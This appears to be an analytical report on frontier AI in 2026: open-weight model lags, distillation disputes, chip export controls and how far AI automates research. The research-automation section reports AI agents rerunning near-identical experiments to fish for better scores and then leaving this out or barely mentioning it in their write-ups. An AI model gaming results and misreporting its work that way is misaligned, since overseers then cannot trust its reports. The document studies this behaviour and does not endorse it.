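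The supply of strong open models therefore depends on a few companies' business decisions. Chinese companies have released most of the best ones. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 and, by Raschka's measure, matched a closed model from about six months earlier. The best Chinese open model was then about three months behind closed models.

### How far open-weight models trail

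Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model and finding out when a closed model first did as well. Some use general indexes of capability, while governments have concentrated on hacking ability.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on attacks against a simulated company network. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, combined public and private benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch describes in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months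 behind on cyber*, Barry applied Epoch AI's index method to hacking benchmarks alone.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months (90 per cent range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
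| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend partly on what counts as catching up. In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The 2025 estimate also averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the 2026 one averaged it over days. That change could explain part of the apparent growth from three months to four.

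The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If open developers released a new best model every four months, each three months behind at release, the lag would range from three to seven months and average five.

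### Why private tests show a larger gap

Developers find it harder to target a benchmark whose questions are kept private. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 show the same pattern in a single comparison:

| Benchmark | Access | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
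|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 |

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Targeted training is probably not the whole explanation, because both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests, which leaves little room for a gap there.

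Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions away from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower the score. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results.

How Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models also depends on the task. In July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a public leaderboard for building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In the same month, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly found it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models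 reached step 28.5. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

### Stronger models that nobody outside can test

All these measurements start from the day a closed model becomes available to testers, which can be long after its developer finished it. The lag between finished models is:

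public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

After training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished the related Mythos model in mid-February 2026. If Anthropic held back Fable 5.1 for 114 days and Moonshot held back Kimi K3.1 Pro for 30, the 64-day lag between their releases would mean a 148-day lag between the ends of their training. The 30-day figure is a guess, since Moonshot does not publish its delay.

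A comparison of released models also misses any lead a company has in unreleased models, such as the two Anthropic had in November 2026.

Restricting a model does not stop others from developing similar abilities. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks without help, and gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could do this too, though this does not establish that the two models are equally good at it. In those five months, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

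### Whether the followers are getting closer

In June 2026, Dborin extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on the date in his title, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index.

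Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open models. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools), and find that the time open developers need to match the first closed model roughly halves from one period to the next. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. But three periods are a very short trend, and the comparison across 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had grown since. In hacking, AISI found that the gap had shrunk, after being six to ten months for most of 2025.

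Even a short lag does not show that open developers could reach a new capability first. A closed company began each period that Cloutier and colleagues describe, and the gap widened again each time. Epoch AI also notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more compute than most of their rivals.

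## Copying from rivals' models, and what happens when chips are withheld

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, rivals can train their own models on the answers it sells. This form of distillation gives a developer with few chips some of the benefit of a competitor's larger budget. American companies accuse Chinese developers of using it on a huge scale. The United States also restricts the chips those developers can buy, so their progress is the best available evidence of how far copying and clever methods can make up for a lack of compute.

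### How copying from a closed model works

The developer sends many prompts, such as programming tasks, to the stronger model, or teacher. It throws away the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the good ones token by token. It can also use the teacher to generate tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade the student's attempts.

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and p(w) is the student's, training reduces:

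loss = −Σ q(w) × log p(w)

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the token that the model, the teacher, picked. The loss for a student trained on that token is −log p(chosen token), where p is the student's probability. If the teacher picks tokens according to its probabilities, this loss equals, on average, the cross-entropy against the teacher's full set of probabilities, but a student that sees only text needs more of it to learn as much.

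The most useful text for copying a model is the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic hide most of it, partly to make copying harder.

### What distillation buys

DeepSeek ran a clear public test in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and used no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI compared the students with their teacher on school competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond):

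| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

In DeepSeek's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent on AIME, 74.6 on MATH and 49.9 on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student therefore beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, at mathematics but did far worse at science, which depends more on stored knowledge.

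The training was very cheap. The examples hold 4 billion tokens, at about 5,000 tokens each. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs $900–1,800 at the rental prices used for final runs. An outsider could have bought 4 billion tokens from R1 for about $9,000 at its launch price. But Alibaba had already used thousands of times as much compute to pretrain the student as this training required.

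DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model learned much less from its own trial and error than from a strong teacher model. It scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled version.

Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same GPQA score without distillation would have taken several times as much pretraining compute, and reaching the same MATH score a hundred times as much or more. The difference suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the test. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch guesses that training without distillation can take a few times as much compute. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, are consistent with this guess. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models do worse on some benchmarks,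 especially those that test recall of facts.

### Where copying falls short

Small student models lose some of the teacher's abilities, as the table shows. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of the teacher's size kept the same breadth of abilities. A developer can also choose prompts that resemble popular benchmarks, which raises the student's scores more than its general ability.

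Imitating another model's outputs is a poor substitute for practice on long tasks. A model that uses tools has to recover from its own mistakes, which may differ from those of the model it imitates. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that strong reasoning across many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer that copies a rival's model therefore still has to build tasks and graders for this training and pay for the compute.

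The owner of a teacher model also decides who can use it. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. Some distillation methods need closer access than customers get. Meta trained smaller Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still being trained, which gave the smaller models far more material than a customer could collect by querying it.

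### Whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI examined whether developers who spend far less can keep up by inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods or distilling the leaders' models. Each of these would narrow the gap only if it helped poorer developers more than richer ones.

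A shortage of chips does encourage invention. Besides GRPO, DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when processing long texts. A company with very large training runs may avoid such experiments because it would lose more money if one failed. But it can test more ideas and pay more for researchers, and some methods work better at larger scale. Epoch therefore expects richer companies to invent faster, as Google and OpenAI have in the past.

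That history is weaker evidence than it looks. By Barnett's count, the transformer's published experiments needed only eight chips, so Google's advantage in 2017 may have been its people. Epoch acknowledges the objection but replies that the richer companies still made the discoveries.

Replication saves a follower some research, but the leaders can copy too. They read Chinese developers' papers and can examine their open models. Epoch also cites an economic study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by companies with similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value is a very indirect measure of what an AI developer learns from its rivals, so the study is weak evidence on whether replication could offset a tenfold gap.

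Of the three, distillation favors weaker developers the most, because they have more to learn from stronger developers' models. Epoch thinks it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but probably does not close it.

The measured lags allow a rough check on that guess. With the same methods and a tenth of the compute, a follower should trail by 15 months if catch-up progress is sixfold a year, or by 10 months if it is 16-fold. Most measurements put the best open models, which are mainly Chinese, three to eight months behind. A lag of t years corresponds to a compute gap of:

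R = g^t

For a five-month lag, R is about 2 if g = 6 and about 3 if g = 16. Followers with a tenth of the compute therefore seem to make up the remaining factor of three to five in some other way, which fits Epoch's estimate for distillation.

The check has several weaknesses. Benchmark scores may overstate the followers' abilities, and the leaders do not release all their models. The tenfold figure is for total spending on compute, and the gap in final training runs may be smaller. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the real gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

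### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

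| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for reinforcement learning |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

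The three probably benefited by very different amounts. If an exchange holds 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, over thirty times what DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. Lambert thinks roughly this much data could noticeably improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hold about 1.5 billion tokens, less than it generated from R1 for those students. That is too little to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, unless Claude's grades were unusually valuable.

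The alleged copying then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Anthropic also accused Z.ai of collecting Claude's reasoning through 273 fraudulent accounts. Several of the companies had found ways to extract Claude's normally hidden reasoning.

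Anthropic said that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over one ten-day period. Moonshot allegedly saved some of these conversations for training.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected American officials' accusations of industrial-scale distillation, saying they had no basis in fact or law, Caixin reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and has long supported export controls. It argues that rapid Chinese progress does not show that those controls are ineffective, because the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

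Counting exchanges cannot settle that claim. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but nobody has published a comparison between a leading Chinese model and an otherwise identical one trained without Claude's answers. The largest alleged campaign came from Alibaba, a major cloud company, so developers may copy because copying is a cheap way to improve a model, not only because they lack chips.

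### Kimi K3 and the chips behind it

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3. Liu (2026) reported in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* that the model revived the debate DeepSeek had started about whether better design could make up for China's limited access to chips. Some people in the industry feared that the American lead had shrunk to weeks.

Moonshot published results for its K3 model on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. K3 also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. It matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, so it could help Moonshot save compute.

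But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or tool use, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. scaling01 estimated K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 155.5, about five months behind the American frontier. K3's wins are also less surprising given its 2.8 trillion parameters, which may be nearly twice as many as Opus 4.8 has.

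On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5 to build K3. He presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers, and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made that possible (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers.

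Xian's dates make it implausible that Moonshot used Fable throughout K3's training, but they do not rule out copying near the end. A developer can add another model's answers in the last weeks of training, and scaling01 counts 37 days between the two launches, not 15. Moonshot could also have trained on answers from older models. According to Anthropic's September account, most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus models.

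Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). American rules bar the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, to Chinese companies. Nvidia and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with Kratsios, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

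According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, the American technology publication The Information later reported that Nvidia chips outside China had been crucial to K3's development. If the report is right, K3 does not show what a developer can do without advanced American chips, even though Moonshot had less compute than its American rivals.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

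The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent those chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, announced a rule in November to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

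Cornelißen puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the utilisation assumed in the worked example for final runs, 750 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them 12 years. The limit therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute to reproduce an older model, but far too little for a large frontier run at one site.

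A developer might split a training run across several data centres if the rule does not count them together. This would be difficult because the largest public training runs over the internet are still far below 10²⁶ FLOP.

The rental market gave an early sign that Chinese demand was falling. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent from the end of October, to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a small fall could have other causes.

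### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

On 26 November, Reuters reported that both companies were having trouble. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month, but was now aiming for the end of the year. The new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, which fits the six-month interval. A one-year interval would delay Kimi K4 to about mid-2027.

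Stronger protection against distillation also helped delay GLM-5.5, according to one source, and slowed Moonshot's work, according to another. Moonshot then began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The company was also trying to rent more chips in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

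Z.ai depends less on foreign data centres because it has partly opened its own, which runs on Chinese chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size.

All the information about the delays comes from unnamed people, and Cornelißen added no independent confirmation the next day. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters. The new rule can explain little of GLM-5.5's failure to appear in November, because the rule took effect only a week before the report. A model four times as large as the company's previous one could be late for ordinary technical reasons. Moonshot's twelve-month interval is a forecast that assumes it loses all its overseas compute, and so far it has lost at most part of it.

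### What the Chinese experience says about compute

One interpretation is that developers need a lot of compute and access to stronger models, so restrictions on both slow them down. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe and its move to new teacher models support this. If Claude's answers or rented Nvidia chips were unimportant, Chinese companies would have had little reason to work so hard to get them.

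The other interpretation is that restrictions only encourage better methods. Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier through four years of export controls. Whenever they lost one source of chips or of answers from rivals' models, they found another. GLM-5.4 may show that they can also get more from a smaller model.

The best-known Chinese successes are weak evidence that companies can do without American chips, though. For V3, DeepSeek used H800s, which complied with the first version of the controls and which Nvidia could legally sell until late 2023. K3 reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad. Both companies used compute efficiently, but they still had access to good American hardware. Much of their success may therefore be due to gaps in the controls rather than efficient methods.

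The evidence best fits the view that chip controls slow developers down without stopping them. If Moonshot released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. The lag could grow more if weaker hardware also makes the models worse. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was much less certain about the longer term because China might make enough chips of its own.

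GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should be a better test than any model so far. If Z.ai can train a model with 3 trillion parameters on Chinese chips and stay within six months of the frontier, American chips will look much less essential. If both companies fall a year behind, compute will be a likely explanation. But better protection against distillation will make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from having fewer chips and how much from having fewer answers to copy.

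## Whether AI systems can supply the research labour

A developer short of skilled people might get help from AI systems that can do research. If such systems could replace experienced researchers, a lack of skilled people would no longer hold back anyone who had the models and enough chips to run them. But the company with the strongest model would gain the most, because it could use that model for its own research before anyone outside had access.

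The engineering in AI research includes writing code, keeping training runs going and carrying out experiments that somebody has specified. Research also requires judgement about which ideas to try and when to abandon them. AI systems now do much of the engineering at the leading companies, but they are still much weaker at choosing what to try.

### Engineering

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

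Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the eightfold rise implies if coding and other work depend on each other. Suppose coding took half of an engineer's time and each piece of code still needed as much other work as before. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that the engineer could then produce only twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce code they would once have considered not worth the effort. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

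The largest measured gains are on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up this much.

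AI systems can also do some work that newcomers find difficult. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

But AI agents are not yet reliable at engineering. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November showing that the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

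### Choosing what to try

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

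GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method, while Fable 5's brought no improvement. The 15 per cent figure compares results after similar training times. A more generous assessment, which ignores that Sol's method slowed training, would give 35 per cent. Sol's improvement also seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made useless methods look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own. A company using such agents would have to check all their results.

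Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Epoch gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but no model matched the original result. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. These results are discouraging for a newcomer that hopes to turn published papers into working methods without experienced staff, though Epoch tested only one method.

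In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents broader questions, taken from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full internet access. It had to write a paper worth publishing, which the researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed.

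The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like the authors' own but discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Automated reviewers found many of the faults the authors later noticed, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

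Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written the submissions. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures.

METR found a similar weakness in November 2026, when it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had previously found that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling about every four months. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, for example, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

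Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model's step was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time.

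AI systems choose much better when they can measure their progress. In April 2026, Anthropic asked agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's performance under weak supervision and its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In August, Anthropic reported that agents' best method for reducing failures such as deception in small models also beat experienced researchers' ideas.

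Even on measurable tasks, the agents may mostly recombine what people already know. Prime Intellect asked several recent models to improve a small training program without internet access, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results.

### How much judgement research needs

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI systems back much. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI systems are already good at this kind of work. If people spend their time setting directions, each can supervise far more research than before.

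The remaining human work could still limit the pace. If people must do a fraction h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times as fast, research speeds up by:

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If h, the share of the work that people must still do, is 5 per cent, research can go at most 20 times as fast, however good the AI is at everything else. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

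A better AI model can help by doing more research with the same compute or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these effects in an economic model where research tasks depend on one another. In that setting, doing the automated tasks more efficiently has a limited effect while people still have to do the rest. It therefore matters more whether AI can take over choosing experiments than whether it can write code even faster.

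### How much AI has sped up research so far

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

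*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1- to 2.9-fold, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR could not tell whether this reduction arose because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

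The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The estimate is probably more informative about coding and mathematics than about work without clear answers.

The finding changed some forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much speedup by November below 4 per cent. They now expect that in 2027 a company would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Lifland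 and colleagues' forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate and on extending recent trends, so it would weaken if judgement improved more slowly than coding.

### Whether computing power would still limit research

Even a perfect AI researcher would need chips for experiments, which already cost companies several times as much as final training runs. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this formula:

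Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and a is the weight given to compute. The number r determines how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − r). When σ is near zero, the inputs are useful only together, and when it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

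Suppose that a = 0.5 and r = −1. As L grows without limit, the labour term disappears and leaves Y = (0.5 ÷ K)^(−1) = 2K. Unlimited research labour can therefore no more than double output from a starting point where K and L are equal. If r is above 0, the labour term grows without limit and so does output. The table gives research output when compute stays at 1:

| Research labour | r = −4 (σ = 0.2) | r = −1 (σ = 0.5) | r = 0.5 (σ = 2) |
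|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 1.19 | 2 | Unlimited |

The formula also shows why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress much more important than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If research output determines the pace of progress and compute stays fixed, raising output 1.7-fold takes 2.6 times as much labour at r = 0.5 and 5.7 times as much at r = −1, while at r = −4 no amount of labour is enough.

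In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline estimate suggested that compute and labour are strong substitutes, so compute need not limit AI systems that improve themselves. But when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, their estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves little without more compute.

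The two results differ because they measure compute differently. If w is the wage and p is the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will choose:

K ÷ L = (a ÷ (1 − a) × w ÷ p)^σ

Suppose that over a decade wages double, the price of a FLOP falls tenfold and a company's compute per researcher rises 1,000-fold. Wages have risen 20-fold relative to the price of compute, so σ is ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20), or about 2.3. The company appears to have replaced labour with compute very easily.

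Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew 1,000-fold and that only experiments near that size are useful. Each useful experiment now costs 100 times as much, or 50 times as much relative to wages, but the company still runs the same number per researcher, so σ is zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same spending can support opposite conclusions.

Which estimate is better depends on how much research needs experiments near the size of the final training run. Many published inventions needed little compute, but some methods have to be tested at large scale. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their measures of research compute and wages are limited. Their data are also about human researchers, and AI researchers might use compute differently.

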